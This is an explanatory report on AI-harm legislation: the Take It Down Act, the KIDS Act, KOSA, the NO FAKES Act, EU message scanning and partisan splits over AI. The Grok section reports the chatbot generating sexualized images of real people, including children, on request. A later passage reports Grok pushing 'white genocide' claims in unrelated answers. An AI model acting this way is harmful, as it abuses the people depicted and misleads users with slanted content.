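The act's criminal provisions took effect in May 2025 and its platform provisions on May 19, 2026. The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025).

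The criminal part makes it an offense to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
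- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

If a forged image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove only an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

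This offense does not apply to images that already count as child pornography under older federal law, which still covers them. For minors, the act mainly adds intimate images that do not meet the older definition, such as some nudes. The federal ban on generated CSAM therefore comes from the older law, though Hayden describes the act as making publication of such material a federal crime.

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who opened the House debate, also described the act too broadly. He told members about a teacher who had used yearbook photographs to make explicit images of his students, and said the bill would have fully criminalized the man's actions. But the act punishes publishing such images or threatening to publish them, not making or possessing them.

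The part on platforms applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A person who finds such an image of herself sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

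The word "identical" limits the requirement, since anyone can crop an image and post it again. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the law, advises platforms to keep a digital fingerprint of each removed image so they can block it if it reappears, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

A platform that fails to comply breaks a federal trade rule and risks a civil penalty for each violation. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088, and the FTC can adjust it for inflation. Victims cannot sue a platform under the act. A separate measure, the DEFIANCE Act, covers the right to sue over deepfakes.

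Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and when it passed the agency opened a website for complaints (FTC 2026). In late September the agency was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that had ignored a request. It does not appear to have announced a case against a platform by early December. Prosecutors moved sooner because the criminal part of the law had already been in force for a year. Inside Privacy counted one conviction and two recent arrests around the time the platforms' deadline passed.

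### What do the act's critics object to?

Like Massie, several other critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act dispute its methods. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* lists people at The Future of Free Speech, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union among the act's opponents. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, welcomed action against what it called a serious harm but warned that this law could threaten privacy and free speech.

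One of their worries is false requests. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 doubtful requests, of which 10 are valid. If it removes everything, it takes down 990 lawful posts but faces little legal risk, because the act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith when the circumstances suggest it is unlawful. If it leaves everything up, it risks 10 penalties, which would total more than half a million dollars at the 2025 maximum. A platform with only 48 hours to decide will probably remove too much. The signature and the statement of good faith may deter some people from lying, but the act contains no penalty for a false request and no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest its removal. The exception for matters of public concern appears only in the act's criminal part.

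Encrypted services pose a different problem. The act exempts email but not messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging platforms among the services the act covers. A company that cannot read its users' messages cannot search them for an image. The Daily Dot reports that critics fear the government could demand a way into such services. The act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which might give an encrypted service a defense, but that will remain uncertain until the FTC or a court decides.

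Critics also fear that the government will enforce the law selectively. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the bill himself, because "nobody gets treated worse online than I do". Massie cited concerns that Trump could use it to threaten his critics.

The sponsors did not answer any of this in the House debate. The vote was certain to go their way, so they had little need to persuade anyone. All six members who spoke were in favor, and they talked mostly about victims and the failures of technology companies. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who helped lead the bill, suggested that websites should act even faster than the 48 hours allowed.

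### Why does nobody take the other side?

Four features of this harm help to explain the agreement. When an image of a real child is altered, police and parents can identify the victim. The taboo against sexual images of children is older than the technology. Legislators already had a criminal law to extend, and WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that states have typically done so. Finally, the offenders who want these images cannot organize in public, so no party has a reason to take their side and turn this into a position issue.

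These features do not always occur together, which makes it possible to see which of them matter.

| Kind of image | Identifiable victim | Settled taboo | Older criminal law | Open supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image of a real child | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wholly synthetic image of a child | Often none | Yes | Yes, within constitutional limits | Hardly any |
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | Yes | Still forming | Patchy | Hardly any |

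State legislators were about as willing to act on sexual deepfakes of adults as on generated CSAM. By Hayden's count, 23 states passed laws on generated CSAM between 2023 and 2025, and 22 passed laws on sexual deepfakes of adults. This suggests that agreement does not require a settled taboo and an older criminal law, since lawmakers should otherwise have been slower to act on deepfakes of adults. State laws are a better test of this than the vote in Congress, because the Take It Down Act covered children and adults together, and a vote against it would also have been a vote against protecting children.

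Fewer states may have laws that cover adults. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in January 2026, but only 18 of them covered both children and adults. Hayden finds that nearly every state covers children, so most of the other 28 probably don't cover adults.

An identifiable victim and the absence of open supporters therefore seem to be enough for the parties to agree on the goal. The older taboo and the older laws seem to matter more for how easily legislators can write a rule. For images of adults, Congress had to deal with consent, public concern and proof of harm, all of which people can dispute. Synthetic images of children raise the opposite problem, because the taboo is as strong as ever but there may be no victim whose injury would justify the ban in court.

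### Grok and the bans abroad

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives an estimate of three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. NAAG treats those 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, is more cautious. Many of the images put people in bikinis, and he says only that some of those of children may be illegal.

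A bipartisan group of 35 state attorneys general appealed to xAI over the images. Musk at first joined the trend, replying "perfect" to a picture of himself in a bikini, but later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users. People who say that Grok made sexual images of them have sued xAI, and xAI has sued a user. The two sides dispute who is to blame for the images, but neither defends them, which is how Stokes expected people to argue about a condition that everyone dislikes.

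The dispute over tools is different because they have defenders. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which makes clothed people in photographs appear naked, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick has no sympathy for the apps or for Musk, but he agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad.

Britain and the European Union have also acted against AI tools. Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material, according to the bdnews24.com article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). It is also banning nudification tools and plans to let authorized testers check whether models can produce sexual images of children. IWF wants the government to go further and require companies to make their systems safe before release. In a poll by the research firm Savanta,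 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

The EU has banned "nudifier" applications, but some member states had still not made generated CSAM a crime when IWF reviewed the law. EU lawmakers were negotiating a directive to criminalise it in every member state in March 2026, and in October IWF was still urging them to act.

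## Why do people who agree on protecting children disagree about the law?

A legislator can support protecting children without taking anything away from anyone, but a law has to specify who must do what, and those it would burden usually object. Their objections tend to come from debates much older than AI, about free speech, privacy and the powers of the states. In 2026 the House and a Senate committee each approved measures on children's online safety that also covered AI chatbots, but by early October the two chambers had not agreed on a common text.

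### The proposals on chatbots and children

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of rule, which differ greatly in how much they ask of companies:

- Parental controls let a parent see or limit how a child uses a chatbot.
- Age checks make a company find out which of its users are minors.
- A ban would keep minors off some products altogether. The GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering minors AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.
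- Liability would let people sue a developer whose product harmed them.
- A duty of care is a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The House package is called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into one in March and advanced it on a party-line vote. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a rewrite, which passed the House on June 29 by 267 votes to 117.

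The package would require parental controls for chatbots. It would also require the strongest privacy settings by default for minors on social media, ban private messaging for children under 13 and disappearing messages for teenagers under 17, and require age verification on pornographic websites (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

House leaders brought up the KIDS Act under an expedited procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill needed 256 of the 384 votes cast and got 267. A year earlier, only two House members had voted against the Take It Down Act. The KIDS Act still had support from both parties, since Republicans won only 220 House seats in 2024 and more than forty of the votes for the bill must have come from outside the party.

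On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced four bills of its own. They would make AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic add privacy safeguards for children and create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). The best known is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Blumenthal, who leads the Democratic support for KOSA, had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

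The chambers seem close on chatbots, since both would give parents more control. They disagree mainly about social media, and that dispute is also delaying the chatbot safeguards because legislators put the two subjects in the same packages.

### What the House and Senate dispute

Blackburn's KOSA would place a duty of care on social media platforms to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version would require platforms to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists these as threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception.

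Suppose a platform's feed shows a 14-year-old hundreds of extreme dieting videos and she develops an eating disorder. Under the Senate bill, the question would be whether the company took reasonable care in designing the feed. Eating disorders are not on the House list, so that part of the House bill would not require the company to have a policy on them.

But the dieting videos are probably legal speech. Critics of the duty of care expect platforms to remove a lot of lawful material to protect themselves, and a filter could easily fail to distinguish a forum for people recovering from anorexia from one that encourages it. Much of what is on the House list is already illegal, so a company can act against it with less risk to lawful speech. Free-speech groups still dislike the House bill. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call that the government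 can pursue people who use a service to cause harm, but that the First Amendment does not let it redesign the service.

This dispute divides the two chambers more than the two parties. The Senate passed a similar version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, and by June 2026 the bill had 76 co-sponsors. In the House, the committee's leading Republican and leading Democrat both backed a deal without the duty of care. Technology companies like neither bill but seem to prefer the House's. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are used to working under a "reasonable" standard, whereas a duty of care is less tested. Fifteen children's and medical groups also endorsed the House bill.

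Preemption did divide the parties, at least at first. The June rewrite was meant to address Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). It allowed states to keep or pass laws stricter than the federal one, and Pallone described the result as "a floor, not the ceiling". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, still argued that companies could use the House bill to get lawsuits against them thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone answered that states could still enforce stronger laws, even a duty of care. He and Cantwell both want states to be able to act, but they disagree about how judges would read the text.

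Sponsors in both parties disagree with civil-liberties groups about age checks. The House bill explicitly requires them only for pornographic websites, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that it would in effect require them elsewhere too. Platforms would have to give special protection to anyone they "know" is a minor. To avoid liability, Mullin argued, they would have to sort teenagers from adults, probably using identity documents, face scans or software that estimates age from behavior, so adults would have to prove their age too. Digital-rights activists make the same complaint about KOSA.

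Some legislators, including Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, are pushing to go further on age and ban social media accounts for children under 16. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that a House committee had already turned an earlier ban proposed by Houchin into a requirement that platforms get a parent's consent before processing a younger child's data.

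Privacy comes up on both sides of these arguments. The June rewrite added data protections for minors, which Democrats wanted. But a company that must handle children's data more carefully may first have to collect more data from everyone to find out which users are children.

| Dispute | Who would bear the cost | Older argument | Main dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Social media companies, and users whose lawful posts they might remove | Free speech | House against Senate |
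| Preemption | States that want stricter rules | Federalism | Party until June 2026, then supporters of the House bill against supporters of the Senate bill |
| Age checks | All users, including adults | Privacy and anonymity | Sponsors in both parties against civil-liberties groups |
| Data protection for minors | Companies that use or sell the data | Privacy | Party until June 2026 |

Shortly before Congress left for its pre-election recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. On October 9, Houchin still hoped for a compromise package after the midterm elections but knew of no talks on her age limit during the recess. Roll Call described the duty of care as the largest difference between the two bills, with members of each chamber unwilling to compromise on it.

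### Unauthorized digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a real person's voice or appearance. Hardly anyone defends using one to run a scam or to make a singer appear to say something they never said. The Senate's proposed response, the NO FAKES Act, would give every American an intellectual property right in their own voice and visual likeness.

Under the bill, a person could license the right or demand that a platform take down a replica made without permission. Heirs could inherit the right, which would end no later than 70 years after the person's death (Manfredi, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*). People and companies that distribute unauthorized replicas would be liable. So would a platform that hosts one knowing the person shown did not consent (S&P Global, 2026). The bill would also prohibit products designed mainly to make such replicas.

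Under the NO FAKES Act, platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorized replicas could face penalties of up to $750,000 for each embodiment of an unauthorized work, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other uses. Someone who thinks a platform removed a post by mistake can send a counter-notice, a safeguard the Take It Down Act lacks. The 2026 version also protects nonprofit libraries and educational institutions acting without a commercial purpose, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

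The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18 by a voice vote, with no dissent. The bill had eight sponsors from each party, led by the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons. But three Republicans (Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt) and one Democrat (Alex Padilla) noted concerns, mostly about free speech. Senators who had raised such concerns said they thought they could resolve them before a vote of the full Senate, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. A senator voting in committee on those terms can support the bill's goal and leave the argument about its text for later.

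On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, Cruz asked whether the law might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

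The bill's exemption for parody doesn't settle Cruz's worry, because a platform has to decide whether a video is parody before any court does, and removal is the safer choice, as it is under the Take It Down Act. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, predicted that platforms would remove too much and called the counter-notice system unworkable. EFF objects to the choice of remedy. In *Tell Congress* (2026), Trendacosta argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas.

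Industry is divided too. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, as do the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the recording industry's trade association. Large platforms can probably afford a takedown system more easily than small ones, and Padilla asked for obligations that better fit services of different kinds and sizes.

Cruz, who co-led the Take It Down Act, evidently accepts takedown requests for intimate images but resists them for likenesses in general. Satirists have much more reason to imitate a politician's voice than to publish a fake nude.

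### Scanning private messages in Europe

Governments in the European Union have argued for years over whether messaging services should search private messages for CSAM. Almost all of them want less CSAM, but they disagree about searching the messages of people who aren't suspected of a crime.

EU rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, which could have made the voluntary scanning that some companies already did illegal. A temporary law passed in 2021 exempted this scanning without requiring it, and in 2024 legislators extended the law to April 3, 2026.

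In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a permanent law that would make scanning compulsory. A court or an independent authority could issue a "detection order" requiring a service to look for known abuse images, new ones, and attempts by adults to groom children. Software can find known images fairly reliably by comparing digital fingerprints, but it can only estimate whether a new image shows abuse or a conversation is grooming. If a service carried a billion images a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent images every day.

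End-to-end encryption makes the conflict sharper. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read an encrypted message, so a company under a detection order would have to inspect it on one of those devices. Supporters of compulsory scanning point out that offenders could otherwise move to encrypted services. Opponents answer that software that can search everyone's phone for one kind of material could later search for another.

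The European Parliament took the opponents' side on encryption in November 2023. Its position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited detection orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. National governments, which must also approve the law, could not agree. Four governments can block a proposal if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and Germany has nearly a fifth. Belgium called off a vote in June 2024 for lack of support. Denmark did the same in October 2025, after Germany refused to back compulsory scanning. Germany's Social Democratic justice minister and the leader of the Christian Democrats in its parliament both spoke against scanning people's messages without suspicion. At least in Germany, then, the question did not divide the main governing parties.

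In November 2025, after more than three years, the governments agreed on a common position. It dropped compulsory scanning and would make permanent the exemption under which companies were already scanning voluntarily. The agreement did not change the law, because the governments still had to negotiate a final text with the Parliament.

### How a method divides people who share a goal

Each detail in a law can drive away people who support its goal. Suppose that all 100 members of a legislature want to protect children, but a different 20 would vote against a bill over each of its three disputed clauses. Each clause has 80 supporters, but the bill has only 40. Real bills lose fewer votes this way, because legislators will accept a clause they dislike to get one they want, but a bill can still be less popular than any of its clauses.

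The amount of disagreement needed to stop a bill depends on the procedure. Under the House's expedited procedure, more than a third of those voting must oppose the bill, and opponents of the KIDS Act came close, with 30%. In the Senate, a single member can hold up a bill, as Paul did with KOSA and Cruz did with the NO FAKES Act. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote on either bill, but they might prefer to use the time for something else. A stalled bill is therefore weak evidence that legislators are deeply divided, especially if it has 76 co-sponsors.

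A concrete method does not always cause a split. The Take It Down Act also imposed costs on platforms, but it applies to a narrow class of images that hardly anyone would defend publishing. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act could affect teenagers talking about depression or comedians mocking a president, so a legislator who objects can say she is protecting respectable people. An older dispute seems to stop a bill only when the bill's method affects conduct that people will openly defend.

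### Is child protection a cover for something else?

Some critics think lawmakers use the shared goal of protecting children to pass measures that would fail on their own. MediaPost's opinion column *The KIDS Act Isn't Child Safety, But A Political Escape Hatch* (2026) makes that accusation in its title and presents Big Tech as the beneficiary. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, likewise argued that the House bill would shield social media companies from lawsuits. Opponents of message scanning in Europe have long suspected that it would open the way to wider surveillance.

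The best evidence for this view comes from efforts to preempt state AI laws. A deal to stop states from regulating AI for five years collapsed in 2025. In June 2026 Blackburn's spokesperson said she was negotiating with the White House on "an AI preemption package" that would include KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. Preemption had failed without those protections, so its supporters had an obvious reason to include them.

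But that looks more like an open trade than a disguise, because Blackburn named preemption as part of the package and wanted the protections for their own sake. The trade also didn't work. Raw Story reported that Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, and that he failed to help broker a deal on it.

Adding the goal of protecting children to an unpopular measure does not seem to win enough votes to carry it into law. It gained preemption little support in the House, where the version that limited stricter state laws got through committee on Republican votes alone and Guthrie had to weaken it to win over Pallone. It gained too little support for compulsory scanning in Europe. The NO FAKES Act, which protects adults as much as children, won its unanimous committee vote as a separate bill. The duty of care is harder to judge, because KOSA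 exists only to protect minors and nobody has put the same duty to a vote in a bill that doesn't focus on them.

These votes cannot show anyone's motives, and some supporters may well care more about the attached measure than about children. But in each case other legislators, most of whom also wanted to protect children, read the details and refused their support.

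## Which AI harms divide the parties, and what sets off the division?

Republicans and Democrats divide most clearly over police and military use of AI, and over software that turns away more people of one race than of another. They have agreed more easily on privacy and on making companies disclose how their software works. The best evidence about why comes from state legislatures, which were passing AI laws years before the Take It Down Act.

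Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators and traced how four attempts to regulate AI became law. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of just under 2%. To trace the laws, they reviewed hearings, floor speeches, witness lists and votes from 2019 to 2022. They left out laws that only set up a task force, since the parties have little reason to fight over those.

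### Where state legislators agreed and where they split

Democratic and Republican legislators gave similar answers to the survey's general questions. Sixty-five percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 73%, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Almost all (96%) agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but that statement, like a call for "guardrails", is easy to endorse. The parties divided over particular uses of AI and how far the government should go.

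| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons bring more risk than benefit | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Police use of AI brings more risk than benefit | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Automating jobs brings more risk than benefit | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Personalized recommendations bring more risk than benefit | 53% | 48% | 5 |
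| Self-driving cars bring more risk than benefit | 28% | 31% | 3 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the sampling error on most of these gaps is around 17 points either way, even if the legislators who replied were typical of those who didn't. The gaps on weapons, policing and formal regulation are larger than that, but the gap on automating jobs is not.

A small sample can also hide differences between the parties. National polls in 2026 found gaps of 13 to 22 points on whether the government should regulate AI more, and a survey of 129 people could easily miss a gap of that size. The survey found no significant difference between the parties on whether to start regulating now, but this is weak evidence that they agree.

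The question's wording probably widened the gap on policing. It told legislators that civil rights groups and some researchers thought predictive software simply increased arrests in minority neighborhoods, so a legislator could answer from her views on race and policing without having any views on AI. The pattern may be reversed among the public. Jacobson and colleagues cite a later survey experiment in which Democrats were more willing to support police use of AI for purposes like predicting crime.

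Only 8% of Republicans favored self-regulation by industry, while 53% wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without making formal rules.

### Four cases in three states

Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that such software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. One representative denied that there was any such bias. A spokesman for the state's criminal defense lawyers said that the existing bail system, not the software, was unfair, and that the bill would make that system harder to replace.

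Chaney argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could know how much weight the software gave each factor. The bill narrowly passed committee. The legislature passed it unanimously after he agreed to drop the requirement about bias. The law opens all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk software makes those releases easier. Its director told legislators that transparency was the most important part of the bill, whether or not they found a solution to racial bias. So the change that won over doubters also suited an industry that risk software threatened.

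Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring, also in 2019. Its law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. On the House floor, Republican Representative Davidsmeyer confirmed that the bill only required employers to inform people, and called it a "personal protection bill". The bill passed with support from both parties.

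Two years later, Illinois legislators considered an amendment covering employers who let AI alone decide which applicants get an in-person interview. It would require them to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". It became law, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some opponents thought even a reporting rule would burden small businesses too much.

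In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for sweeping changes.

The next year Colorado passed a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools, set interim rules, and created a working group to develop a longer-term policy. Six academics testified in favor. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause until there were clear rules. This time Republicans split, and some who had fought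 the insurance bill voted yes.

### The four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues draw from these cases four things that can set off a partisan division:

- **Problem definition** is what legislators say is wrong. Transparency united them, and racial fairness tended to divide them.
- **The policy tool** is what the law makes people do. Republicans accepted notice and consent more readily than anything that enlarged the government's role.
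- **Stakeholders** are the people and groups who take part. When business lined up against civil rights groups, both parties got a familiar cue. Academics, and businesses that AI threatened, made agreement easier.
- **The policy area** is the field a bill lands in, such as insurance or criminal justice, with the alliances and quarrels that already exist there.

AI touches many policy fields, so a bill's sponsor has some choice about which field to present it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", where a policy subsystem is the groups, officials and ideas that dominate a subject. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less of a fight about crime. In Idaho, supporters presented their bill as one about the state's use of technology, and a witness helped by describing a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid program.

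Four cases cannot show how much each trigger matters, because several triggers usually occurred together. The insurance bill involved a claim of racial discrimination, organized business opposition, a civil rights coalition and a field in which the parties already disagreed about regulation. Any one of these might have been enough to produce a party-line vote.

The strictness of the rule seems to explain the division least well. Colorado's facial recognition law, which stopped purchases outright, got more Republican votes than its insurance law, which had companies test themselves. Race is a better explanation, because the division grew in Illinois when race was added to the bill and disappeared in Idaho when the sponsor removed it. But witnesses in Colorado's facial recognition debate also raised racial bias, along with several other problems, and that bill kept some Republican support.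 Race seems to divide legislators mainly when it is the center of the argument.

Agreement on a weak rule may also conceal a dispute that legislators have only postponed. A Democrat could vote for notice and consent in Illinois as a first step towards a stronger law, while a Republican could vote for the same bill to prevent one, or to give AI in hiring the state's tacit approval. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus" that may not last once legislators consider tougher rules. The roll call alone would not show whether the agreement was real. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that notice alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

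Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only bills that became law. Republicans dominated Idaho's legislature and Democrats controlled those of Illinois and Colorado, so in each case one party could have passed the bill without the other. The study omits bills that needed votes from both parties and failed to get them, which are the bills where a partisan division would have mattered most.

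The study's data also end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in counties, cities and towns in 2022, and about 500 a year later. Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% and Democratic support from 75% to 84%, which halved the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. Jacobson and colleagues think the chance of cooperation has been shrinking since 2022, but local officials from the two parties at first moved closer together.

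The parties remained further apart on specific policies. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but that Democrats favored more of the proposed remedies. Of all the officials surveyed, 72% supported regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", and 52% supported auditing hiring software for bias. Support for audits was presumably lower partly because the question named a remedy, though it also covered a much narrower use of AI.

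### Algorithmic discrimination

Both parties say they oppose racial discrimination, but they often mean different things by it. Suppose a program that has no data on race screens 1,000 white and 1,000 Black job applicants. It passes 300 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black ones, so Black applicants pass at two-thirds the white rate. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it.

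Democrats generally count unjustified disparate impact as discrimination. A program trained on a company's past hiring may learn to favor certain zip codes or colleges, which can stand in for race. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to find out. On this view, the only real protection is to make companies measure their results, as the Biden White House recommended in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

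The Trump administration objects to treating individuals differently because of their race, and does not regard unequal results as proof of such treatment. On this view, the program in the example judged everyone by the same rule, and a company that adjusted it to even out the results would be discriminating. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he complained that Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

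The parties' leaders therefore disagree about the goal as well as the means. One side wants to remove unjustified differences between groups, and the other wants decisions that ignore group membership. That makes algorithmic discrimination a position issue among politicians, even though all of them would say they oppose discrimination.

Voters may be less divided. Jacobson and colleagues mention earlier research in which concern about bias in hiring often crossed party lines. But someone answering a question about "bias" could have either definition in mind.

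### The political slant of models

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures that showed America's founders and German soldiers in the Second World War as people of various races. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Google apologized and temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Many Republicans saw in the images a political bias that developers had built in on purpose. Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, cites such images. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that put truth first and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

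Supporters of the order argue that people increasingly get their facts from chatbots, that a few companies decide how those chatbots answer, and that taxpayers should not pay for a slanted product. Critics argue that the president has defined neutrality to suit himself. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, but no conservative equivalent. A company that wants federal contracts then has a reason to make its model's answers match the views of whoever is in office. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, urged AI companies to fight the order.

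Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that pushes politics on its users, and the slant is not always to the left. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Preventing political slant is difficult because somebody has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

This dispute is closely connected with the one about discrimination. An image generator trained on pictures from the internet may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. If a developer corrects for that, many Democrats will think the developer has removed a bias, while many Republicans will think the developer has added one. Legislators can't settle such a dispute by finding a cheaper or less intrusive remedy, because one party considers the remedy itself a harm.

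### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump also called Anthropic "woke", in a dispute about military uses of its AI model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

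Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that military decisions belong to the military. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

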